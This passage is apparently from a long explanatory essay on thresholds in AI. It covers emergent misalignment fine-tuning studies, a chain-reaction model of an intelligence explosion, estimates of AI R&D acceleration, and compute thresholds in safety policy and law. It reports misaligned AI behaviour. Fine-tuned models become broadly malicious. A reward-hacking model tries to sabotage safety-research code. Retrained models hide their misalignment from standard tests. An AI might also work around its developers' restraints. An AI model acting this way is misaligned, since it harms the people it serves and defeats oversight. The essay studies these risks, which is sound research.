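Models trained on insecure code often give incoherent answers, which makes them awkward to study. Turner and colleagues therefore trained models on harmful advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports instead. According to *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), they found broad misbehaviour in three families of models and could produce it even with a single rank-1 adapter.

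An adapter is a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original model unchanged. A rank-1 adapter is two lists of numbers, A and B. It measures how strongly the model's internal state matches A, then adds B, scaled by that match, to one layer's output. Everything the model learns from the harmful advice has to act through B's direction, so researchers can track that direction from one training step to the next.

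To detect a turn, Turner and colleagues draw one line from B's position at a given step to its position a few steps earlier, and another to its position a few steps later. They then calculate the cosine of the angle between the lines. On a straight path the lines point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1. It is 0 for a right-angle turn and +1 for a complete reversal. They found that B changed direction within a narrow window of steps, and they matched this turn to a change in how misalignment responded when they scaled the adapter up.

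That scaling is what made the behavioural change visible. Turner and colleagues multiplied the adapter saved at each checkpoint by a constant factor, which strengthens its push on the model's answers, and then measured how often the model misbehaved. A simple calculation shows why this helps. Suppose the chance of a misaligned answer is

1/(1 + e^(6 − 2gx))

where x is how far the adapter has moved towards the harmful direction, from 0 to 1, and g is the factor.

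| Progress towards the harmful direction | Misaligned answers at ordinary strength | Misaligned answers at six times the strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 0.25 | 0.4% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 1.1% | 95% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 99.8% |

At ordinary strength, a tester with a few hundred answers could easily miss the change. Amplifying the adapter reveals the change but also makes it look steeper. In this example, the adapter changes at a steady pace, yet the values in the last column jump. Exact-match scoring can also make steady change look sudden. A jump in the amplified model therefore shows roughly when the harmful direction formed, but evidence that it formed abruptly has to come from the turn in the weights.

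The control parameter in this experiment is the number of training steps, and the order parameter is the share of misaligned answers. The cosine cannot serve as an order parameter because it peaks at the turn and then falls back, whereas an order parameter such as magnetisation has a different value on each side of the threshold.

### How suddenly the behaviour changes

Studies that test models at ordinary strength mostly find a more gradual change. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most runs misalignment grew logarithmically as the training loss fell. *Emergent Misalignment*, which tested a 7-billion-parameter model at every checkpoint, also describes a gradual change. When the researchers trained the model on bad medical data, it began to make things up about 18 to 22 checkpoints before it became malicious. When they trained it on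 mathematical data, it made things up but never became malicious, so making things up does not reliably predict malice.

Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had, on average, acquired 93 per cent of the insecure-coding skill by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. Stopping training early might therefore prevent misalignment while keeping most of the skill, but the right time to stop would be hard to predict, because the last safe checkpoint came anywhere between step 8 and step 36 of a 40-step run. The researchers also counted a model as safe until its difference from a model trained on secure code became statistically significant, so misalignment that rose slowly could have started before they detected it.

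Arnold and Lörch (2025) divided the change in a model's behaviour into components. Alignment accounted for only about 3 per cent of the change and deteriorated last, after style and persona. A sharp change in a model's answers during fine-tuning may therefore be mostly a change in how it writes.

### "An Emergent Mirage"

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) challenge the phase transition most directly, in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and also tried the reverse order. The risky advice made the model misaligned, as in earlier work. About 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to remove the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice had no effect.

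The apparent immunity was an artefact. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when Rao and colleagues matched their lengths, training could again make the model misaligned. They conclude that the effect is brittle and depends on superficial features of the data. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, since controlling for length removed the immunity and left the misalignment in place. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes this point in reply, and adds that the uneven lengths were in answers Rao and colleagues had generated themselves. The datasets in the earlier studies did not have this flaw.

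Rao and colleagues' second criticism concerns the turn in the weights. The cosine spiked at about step 200 of the first round, but behaviour did not change then. In later rounds the cosine rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less. This counts against using the cosine as a general sign of misalignment. It is weaker evidence against Turner and colleagues' result, because Rao and colleagues measured behaviour only at the adapter's ordinary strength, where the change may not show. The misalignment scores they cite for the comparison also come from a larger adapter than the one with the spike.

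The reply objects that the cosine was reported without a chance baseline. If B moved at random, its successive movements would be unrelated and the cosine would average about zero, which is also the value for a right-angle turn. A peak may therefore mean that the direction turned, or only that training had stopped pushing it consistently in any direction.

### Why the broad lesson is easier to learn

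In a paper for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Anna Soligo and colleagues showed that a model can learn to give bad medical advice while remaining helpful about everything else. To get this result, they had to add a penalty, based on KL divergence, for departing from the original model's answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to general misalignment.

They found that the general solution was more efficient than the other, meaning that it fitted the harmful examples better for a given size of change to the model. It was also more stable, meaning that small disturbances to the weights damaged it less. Zhang and colleagues' results are consistent with this. They varied how the learning rate changed during training, looking for a solution that fitted the data equally well with less misalignment, and found none that clearly did so.

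Evans offers an intuitive explanation. The text that models learn from contains hardly any characters who are malicious when writing Python and kind about everything else. Generally malicious characters are more common. This explains where training tends to end up but, like Soares's attractor, does not show that the model changes suddenly.

There may also be more than one general solution. Soligo and colleagues had earlier found that models trained on different harmful datasets shared nearly the same internal direction for misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found that this holds for datasets in a similar format. The directions from medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77, but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the medical-advice direction from a medical-advice model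 cut misaligned answers from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction raised them to 15.3 per cent. A monitor built to detect one direction could therefore miss another.

### The survey that did not see it coming

Soligo and colleagues cite a survey, run by Betley's team before publication, in which experts failed to predict emergent misalignment. The team gave researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. The respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans. They did not know which results were real, so hindsight could not influence their answers, as it did for some people who said after publication that they had expected the finding.

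The survey shows that the experts lacked a good theory, but a better one might have worked. Li and colleagues tested how much of the effect they could predict from the original model. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded the model's internal activity on the harmful training prompts and on 822 ordinary prompts, then measured how far each ordinary prompt was from the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness.

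That figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best-performing layer of each model. The distance also depends on the prompts alone, so it would be the same whether the training data paired them with secure or insecure code. A forecaster could use it to predict where a misaligned model will misbehave, but would need another way to predict whether training will make the model misaligned.

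Some of the uncertainty lies in the system itself. Evans says that the same training on the same data produces models with different degrees of misalignment, and three of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models became misaligned with one random seed but not the other. Li and colleagues found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could shift a model's average harmfulness score by more than 50 points out of 100, but these shifts were partly predictable from the original model's activity. Most of the surprise in the survey therefore seems to come from ignorance that better measurements can reduce, though the outcome of an individual training run may remain partly random.

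### The five tests

Turner and colleagues use training steps as the control parameter, which has the same weakness as in grokking, because the model never settles. The share of harmful examples in the training data would be a better control parameter. Dubiński and colleagues varied this share by training GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4 per cent in every mixture up to 90 per cent insecure code, although training on insecure code alone is known to produce broad misalignment. This looks like a threshold somewhere above 90 per cent.

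When the model had to format its answers as a Python string, the apparent threshold disappeared. The share of misaligned answers was already 22 per cent with 20 per cent insecure code, and rose only to 25 per cent with 90 per cent insecure code. The standard questions had missed a tendency that was already largely in place. On some questions, misalignment rose abruptly beyond a certain proportion of insecure code, but on others it peaked and then declined. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal feature, the "toxic persona", whose activation increases with as little as 5 per cent incorrect data, so it might serve as a progress measure.

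The order parameter, the share of misaligned answers, is hard to measure reliably. Another language model usually judges the answers. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) found that this share ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent for the same set of answers, depending on the judge and the treatment of borderline scores. They also trained a small model on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and the judge marked 5.9 per cent of its coherent answers as misaligned. A rate of a few per cent is therefore not enough to identify a new phase.

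None of the comparisons between models shows that the change becomes sharper with system size. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation concerns how badly large models misbehave, and a larger effect can still develop slowly. Turner and colleagues found the step at which their direction turned by examining the finished run, so nobody had predicted it.

The evidence of danger is stronger here than for most of the other changes, because the measured behaviour is itself harmful. Evans describes an experiment at Anthropic in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks under fairly realistic training. When the researchers used it in a real safety-research codebase, it tried to sabotage the work. As he points out, a model that does this even 5 per cent of the time is unacceptable, however gradually the behaviour developed. Further training may also hide the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained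 misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The models could then pass the standard tests but still misbehave when a question looked like code.

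## Chain reactions and the intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion would happen in the research that produces models, whereas the changes described so far happen within one model or between one model and a larger one. The British statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design a better machine, which could then do the same. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow, and that the first such machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Intelligence Explosion Is Happening Now* quotes this condition.

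Good's argument does not establish how fast machines would improve. If each improvement were half the size of the one before, the improvements would go on forever, but their total would never exceed twice the first. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) therefore asked how much further improvement each improvement leads to. He introduced the question with the example of a nuclear reactor, but said in a footnote that he did not mean to argue by analogy.

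### The multiplication factor

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases two or three more neutrons. Some of these escape or get absorbed, and others split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons in one generation for each neutron in the previous one, so after n generations the number of neutrons is multiplied by kⁿ. Over 100 generations, k = 0.99 leaves 37 per cent of the neutrons, while k = 1.01 gives 2.7 times as many. Over 1,000 generations, the figures are 0.004 per cent and 21,000 times.

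Uranium releases a few neutrons spontaneously, so a reactor below the threshold still has a neutron population that depends on k. If this source adds one neutron per generation, the population settles at 1/(1 − k), which is 10 neutrons at k = 0.9, 100 at 0.99 and 1,000 at 0.999. The reciprocal of the population, 1 − k, falls linearly to zero as k approaches 1, as the reciprocal of the variance does when a magnet cools towards Tc. The population also takes longer and longer to settle, an effect called critical slowing down.

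### Chicago Pile-1

Enrico Fermi's team used this behaviour in 1942, when they built the first reactor out of uranium and graphite bricks in a rackets court at the University of Chicago. Each new layer of bricks raised k, because neutrons passed through more uranium before escaping. The team measured the neutron intensity as the pile grew and extrapolated to the size at which the reaction would sustain itself. According to Yudkowsky, Fermi had calculated that this would happen between layers 56 and 57.

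While the builders added layer 57, they kept cadmium-covered rods in the pile to absorb neutrons. On 2 December they pulled one rod out six inches at a time. After each pull, the neutron level rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m., Fermi ordered another twelve inches and announced that this time the level would keep climbing. It doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down 28 minutes later, after 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

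At that point k was 1.0006, so the population needed about 1,160 generations to double. Doubling took two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons are delayed. These come from the later breakdown of fission products, while the rest, called "prompt" neutrons, come directly from fission. Prompt neutrons alone gave a k of 0.9946, which was too low to sustain the reaction. Yudkowsky writes that with a prompt k of 1.0006, the population would have doubled every tenth of a second. The same 14 doublings would then have taken 1.4 seconds.

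Fermi had predicted to within a layer of bricks where the pile would cross a sharp threshold, and it crossed slowly enough for someone to put the rod back. Yudkowsky emphasised that Fermi could make this prediction because he understood neutrons and uranium. Someone who had only extrapolated from past neutron levels, or added bricks to see what happened, could have caused a disaster. Yudkowsky thought nobody understood thinking well enough to make a comparable forecast for AI, but he hoped people might still be able to work out whether self-improving AI would go critical at all.

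He described three possible outcomes. In an "intelligence fizzle", improvements become so hard to find that reinvesting them achieves almost nothing. For example, if w units of thinking produce an improvement of log w, a million units produce 13.8, and reinvesting those 13.8 units raises the total improvement by about 0.00001. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually speeds up the world economy, perhaps until its doubling time is between a month and a year. In an "intelligence explosion", an AI can rewrite its own software or take over more computers without waiting for new chip factories. The returns from software correspond to prompt neutrons, and those from new factories to delayed neutrons.

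### Doublings of software

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, and Daniel Eth developed the software-only version in 2025. They ask what would happen if AI systems took over all research on AI software while the stock of computers stayed the same. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of compute. The parameter r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

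If R is that total, efficiency is proportional to Rʳ. More efficient software also means more AI research per month from the same computers, so R itself then grows at a rate proportional to Rʳ. Solving this shows that each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes three months, the later ones go as follows:

| r | Second doubling (months) | Tenth doubling (months) | All ten doublings (months) |
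|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.0 | 43 | 160 |
| 0.9 | 3.2 | 6.0 | 43 |
| 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 30 |
| 1.1 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 23 |
| 1.5 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 13 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient. When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into a finite period (under 15 months in the last row). No real software can improve without limit, so r must eventually fall. How far an explosion goes depends on how close the software already is to its maximum efficiency.

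Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives the usual way of estimating r:

r = growth rate of software efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If efficiency grows tenfold in a year while inputs grow fivefold, r is about 1.4. If inputs grow twentyfold, r is about 0.8. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* estimates r for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the range includes values below 1, and the data on inputs and outputs are poor.

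In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and a co-author use starting values of r from about 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2.8 times as long as the last at the low end of that range, and 0.6 times as long at the high end. They estimate about a 60 per cent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. They describe their model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

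One known bias makes r look too high. Some algorithms help more in larger training runs, and past runs kept getting larger, which would not happen with a fixed stock of computers. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in 2026. Its 2025 algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match that model, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3 times. But if the company runs the new algorithms at its 2025 scale of 10²⁵ operations, the old ones need only 2.5 × 10²⁵ to match them, an improvement of 2.5 times.

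Davidson thinks the effect is probably small, because companies measure their progress every few months. But a small correction matters when the estimates are so close to the threshold. In the invented example, the correction reduces the growth in efficiency by about a quarter on a logarithmic scale, which would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data improved compute efficiency 12-fold, and better model designs improved it 3.7-fold. If that holds for frontier models, an AI that could only redesign models would miss the larger source of improvement. It may not, because the study's largest training runs used 10¹⁹ operations, less than a millionth of what frontier models use.

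### Experiments need computers

Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests take compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

With compute fixed, ten times as much labour produces only 3.5 times as much progress. If r describes the return on labour and compute together, and AI multiplies only the labour, then progress accelerates only if 0.55 × r exceeds 1, which raises the threshold for r from 1 to about 1.8. With an r of 1.2, progress would then fizzle out.

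Compute could also put a ceiling on progress, because even unlimited labour may not help once every computer is running an experiment. AI researchers could partly get around this by designing smaller experiments or choosing them better. Nobody has measured well how much this would help, because no research group has ever had vastly more skilled labour than compute. Companies would probably also keep buying chips, which would contribute further progress.

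### Whether a weak version comes first

Paul Christiano argued for a continuous takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He expects developers to build and use AI that is mediocre at improving AI before anyone builds AI that is excellent at it, so research would speed up well before AI could sustain it alone. He calls a takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even this slow takeoff would take growth of 19 per cent a year, about six times the recent rate.

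The pile behaved as Christiano would expect. At k = 0.9, well below the threshold, it was already multiplying its source neutrons by 1/(1 − k), or tenfold. Research could follow the same formula. Suppose AI does a share f of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast, which is twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent. Gains are visible long before full automation, but most of the acceleration comes at the end. People who see only the early gains could easily underestimate what remains, as with the ten-skill task in the section on the sharp left turn.

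AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked for sudden jumps in 38 historical technological trends. In 2020 it reported ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the George Washington Bridge, that had each put at least one trend more than a century ahead of its previous rate. Because the group had partly sought out likely jumps, the study cannot show how common jumps this large are in technology generally. It does suggest that they are unusual but not extraordinarily rare.

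Nuclear weapons are also among the ten. In energy released per kilogram of explosive, they were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend. Physicists predicted this jump from theory, which nobody could have done by extrapolating from earlier explosives. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls calculated in 1940 that about 600 grams of pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, but the threshold for a bare sphere is actually about 50 kilograms, roughly eighty times as much.

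One of the main disagreements about the danger is whether takeoff would be gradual. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to analyse the reasoning in Lex Fridman podcast interviews, and found that disputes about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about causes. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, disagreed about how fast capabilities would arrive and whether people could recover from failures, among other things.

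### A faster year at Anthropic

By late 2026, AI systems were doing enough AI research for outsiders to look for the feedback in company data. The most detailed study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, had access to internal data and staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

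The public part of the case relies on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

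In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of AI progress would take about 10 times as much research labour. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She chooses a higher figure because the easiest improvements get used up sooner. Anthropic staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times. Cotra writes that if this acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

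Whether the acceleration compounds depends partly on its cause. Tadepalli points out that a company whose researchers became more productive would have good reason to give them more compute for experiments. Counting that extra compute separately brings AI's share of the acceleration below half. The blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's change in late 2025 could be a one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, which OpenAI had seen a year earlier. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time reasoning models were introduced, and then held steady. Anthropic's change looks similar.

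This explanation matches the index well, but METR also saw redacted evidence that may count against it. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) fits the published points with a jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos models arrived, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. The index has too few points to determine which explanation is right.

OpenAI's training losses show a bigger change. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models over time. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A one-off improvement would produce a single bend like this, whereas the pace would keep rising if AI did all the research and r were above 1. Nine months of data are not enough to tell whether the pace is still rising.

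Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. This makes a software explosion more plausible, because it shows that models can improve a great deal without much larger training runs, but it does not show that r is above 1, because r also depends on how fast research inputs grew. Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, which supports the objection about experiments.

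### Whether anyone would notice

The model has no sudden jump when r passes 1. In the table, software with an r of 0.9 completes its first three doublings in 9.7 months, and software with an r of 1.1 completes them in 8.5 months. A single delayed training run could hide that difference. The two cases become easy to tell apart after about ten doublings, when the software is a thousand times as efficient as at the start.

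An explosion could also start without r crossing 1, because r may already be above 1. Even then, progress can stay steady as long as people do most of the research, since better software does not produce more people. Progress accelerates once AI does enough of the work, a shift that happens gradually. If improvements get harder to find, r may later fall below 1, which would end the explosion.

Recent experience with a simpler threshold, a doubling in the pace of progress, is not encouraging. In August 2026 Anthropic stated in a public report that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators in the private version of that report. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Greenblatt, who follows the field closely,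 had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Outsiders would notice later than the companies. The charts Kaplan published include three models from August, September and November 2026 that Anthropic had not released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). METR also warns in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

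A company could learn more from experiments than from watching its own progress. Davidson suggests running new algorithms at the previous year's scale and publishing the results, which would correct the bias in r. A company could also withhold AI help from randomly chosen projects and compare their progress with that of the rest, much as Fermi's team compared neutron levels with the rod at different depths. Repeating this every few months would show how the feedback was changing. The resulting forecast would still not be as good as Fermi's, because AI can acquire new research skills between measurements, while uranium bricks always absorb neutrons in the same way.

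### How this threshold differs from a phase transition

The nuclear threshold can reasonably be described as a continuous phase transition. Suppose each neutron leaves either two descendants or none, with k on average. The chance that a neutron's line of descendants never dies out is zero when k is 1 or less and 2(k − 1)/k above that, or about 2 per cent at k = 1.01. This chance grows from zero without a jump, as magnetisation does. But even when k is 1 or less, a line can survive any finite number of generations, so the threshold becomes sharp only as the number of generations grows, whereas a magnet's transition becomes sharp as the number of spins grows.

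Similarly, r = 1 marks a boundary between two kinds of long-run growth. But AI research has no equilibrium state that switches at this boundary, and it has only one history, whereas a nuclear chain reaction has many neutron chains to average over. Capability and its growth rate both change smoothly as r passes 1. An explosion could still look abrupt to people whose institutions take years to react, because the late doublings would take weeks.

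### The five tests

The share of research that AI does is the most natural control parameter. It is more definite than "as AI gets more advanced" because a company can vary it by restricting its researchers' access to AI. Nobody can directly vary r, which summarises how hard the remaining improvements are and changes as researchers make them.

The speed of software progress could be measured on a scale fixed in advance, but it is not an order parameter, because it is well above zero on both sides of the threshold. The rate at which doubling times shrink would be a better choice, because it is zero at r = 1. Estimating that rate requires data from several doublings, and an index made of benchmarks may stop tracking progress as models approach the maximum scores.

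The difference between r = 0.9 and r = 1.1 grows with time, but nobody has proposed a reason it should also grow with the size of the system. A company with more researchers and computers would go through the same doublings sooner, and the boundary between the two cases would be no sharper.

Theory predicts a threshold at r = 1, or at some higher value if experiments are a bottleneck. Nobody knows where the threshold is for most other claims in this field, so this one is more precise, but people still don't know which side of the threshold they are on. Fermi knew both where the threshold was and which side he was on, because he could measure k as the pile grew and each new layer obeyed the same physics as the last.

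The chain reaction analogy does not by itself show that an intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Yudkowsky writes that a hard takeoff is not necessarily bad, since the outcome depends on the AI's goals, and Soares's case for misaligned goals does not require self-improvement. A fast explosion would leave people less time to correct mistakes, which is one reason for the proposals to slow development. Yudkowsky also argues that an AI could be harder to control than a nuclear pile, because uranium bricks do not push the cadmium rod back out, whereas an AI with its own goals might work around whatever its developers use to restrain it.

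## Capability thresholds in safety policies and law

Companies and governments have had to decide when to test AI models and which ones to regulate without knowing whether a dangerous threshold exists or where it is. Several of their rules are based on the idea that capabilities can appear unexpectedly.

### The unexpected capabilities problem

In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Markus Anderljung and colleagues described the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. A frontier model could have dangerous capabilities that nobody predicted or detected, and these could reach users the developer had not foreseen. The paper adds that it is hard to stop a released model from causing harm, and that models can spread quickly. It concludes that regulators should intervene during development, at release and when someone later enhances the model.

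The paper appeared in July 2023, when the jumps that Wei and colleagues had collected were still fairly new and the dispute over metrics had just begun. Its conclusion does not depend on those jumps, because a capability can go undetected even if it grows smoothly. Players of AI Dungeon, for example, discovered abilities that GPT-3 already had. That is enough reason to keep checking a model after its release.

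Later documents make weaker claims. The International AI Safety Report of 2026, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says that new capabilities sometimes emerge unpredictably. It lists this among several technical difficulties, including tests that don't reliably predict how a model will behave in the real world. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, from July 2025, calls on companies to include open-ended testing that might reveal unexpected behaviours or emergent properties. Both passages make sense if "emergent" means only "not foreseen".

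### What a testing schedule assumes

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, required tests for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and at least every three months. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods, so a model that matches another using half the operations has the same effective compute. OpenAI's draft framework of December 2023 called for tests at every doubling, and Google DeepMind's framework of May 2024 aimed for one at every sixfold increase. Anthropic also built in a safety margin so that tests would give a warning before a model became dangerous.

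Such a schedule works only if abilities rise slowly compared with the interval between tests. Suppose the success rate on a dangerous task follows a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, in the logarithm of compute. Let w be the number of factors of ten in compute that take the success rate from 10 to 90 per cent, and let s be the size of one step in the same unit, which is 0.6 for a fourfold increase. The largest rise that can happen within one step is then

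(9^(s/w) − 1) / (9^(s/w) + 1)

| Factors of ten from 10% to 90% | Twofold step | Fourfold step | Sixfold step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 points | 22 points | 28 points |
| 1.3 | 25 points | 47 points | 58 points |
| 1 | 32 points | 58 points | 69 points |
| 0.3 | 80 points | 98 points | 99 points |

The safety margin also depends on the width of the rise. Suppose a company sets its alarm at 10 per cent success, considers 50 per cent dangerous, and tests at each fourfold increase in compute. If the full rise takes a thousandfold increase in compute, getting from 10 to 50 per cent takes about a thirtyfold increase, so at least two tests will fall in between. If the full rise takes only about a doubling, getting from 10 to 50 per cent takes a 1.4-fold increase, and the success rate could be 1 per cent at one test and 99 per cent at the next.

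### How wide real transitions are

There is little evidence on widths, but some results in earlier sections allow rough estimates. GPT-3 went from 8 to 80 per cent on three-digit addition with thirteen times the compute. A logistic curve through those two points has a width of about 1.3 factors of ten, so a fourfold increase in compute could raise the score by 47 points. For the Google models that went from 6 to 13 per cent on programming problems when their size doubled, the same method gives a width of about 1.6 factors of ten in model size. Each estimate uses only two points, which are too few to show whether the curve is logistic.

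Changes within a single training run can be much narrower. In Olsson and colleagues' models, in-context learning developed between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Because that is only a doubling, the whole change could have fallen between two evaluations spaced a fourfold increase apart. A smooth average over many runs, like those Zhao and colleagues found, can also hide an abrupt change from one run to the next.

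Snell and colleagues made forecasts for models trained with up to four times as much compute, which matches the interval between tests in Anthropic's original policy. A company that used their method at each test might therefore learn what to expect at the next one, provided it had training examples of the dangerous task. No one seems to have published transition widths for the dangerous tasks, and outsiders could not easily estimate them because companies seldom disclose how much compute they used to train a model.

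Compute may also be the wrong scale for the intervals between tests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability metrics, and attributed it to reasoning models, which depend heavily on reinforcement learning. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss after pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. On AECI, Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, they scored 130, 133 and 140. Under a schedule based on pretraining loss alone, no new test would have been due between the first version and the last. Anthropic's three-month rule was meant to catch such improvements.

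### What companies do now

Companies have largely moved away from fixed multiples of compute. Anthropic's October 2024 revision kept the factor of four but treated it as one sign that a model was notably more capable, alongside six months of other improvements. The EU code lets companies choose when to run lighter tests, which they can schedule by time, compute or stage of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, proposes that the law require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally.

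Capability is now the main threshold. A technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes frameworks in which developers specify intolerable capabilities in advance, such as helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. One possible test has novices simulate the main steps of an attack, with or without access to a model, and measures how much the model raises their success rate. This test measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does, and its result does not depend on how the model acquired the ability.

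But someone still has to judge whether a model has a named capability. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with the safeguard level Anthropic chose for that model but thought the process for choosing it was breaking down. He doubted that the process would reliably give the right answer for Opus 5. More frequent tests would not fix this kind of problem.

### Training compute in law

Laws still base their thresholds on training compute. Under the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, which brings extra duties. The developer can contest this presumption, and the European Commission can impose the same duties on models below the threshold. California's SB 53, the first US state law on frontier AI safety, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. This total includes compute for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material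 changes to an earlier model, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page.

A compute threshold has practical advantages for lawmakers. Each year the department must recommend whether to update the definition. It has to consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, whether outsiders can verify this, and how simple the rule is. A developer can estimate in advance how many operations training will take, but nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do until someone has trained and tested it.

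A fixed compute threshold becomes less accurate over time because the same amount of compute produces more capability every year. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* argues that such a threshold will miss powerful models trained with less compute and continue to cover older, less efficient ones. It cites a doubling of efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations to train today would need 10²⁵ in about four and a half years, and the faster rates discussed in the previous section would shorten this considerably.

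The clearest evidence of this drift is that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were, according to Kaplan, trained with under 10²⁶ operations, yet some of those models advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning, which makes it comparable with the figure in SB 53. Most of these models would then not count as frontier models in California.

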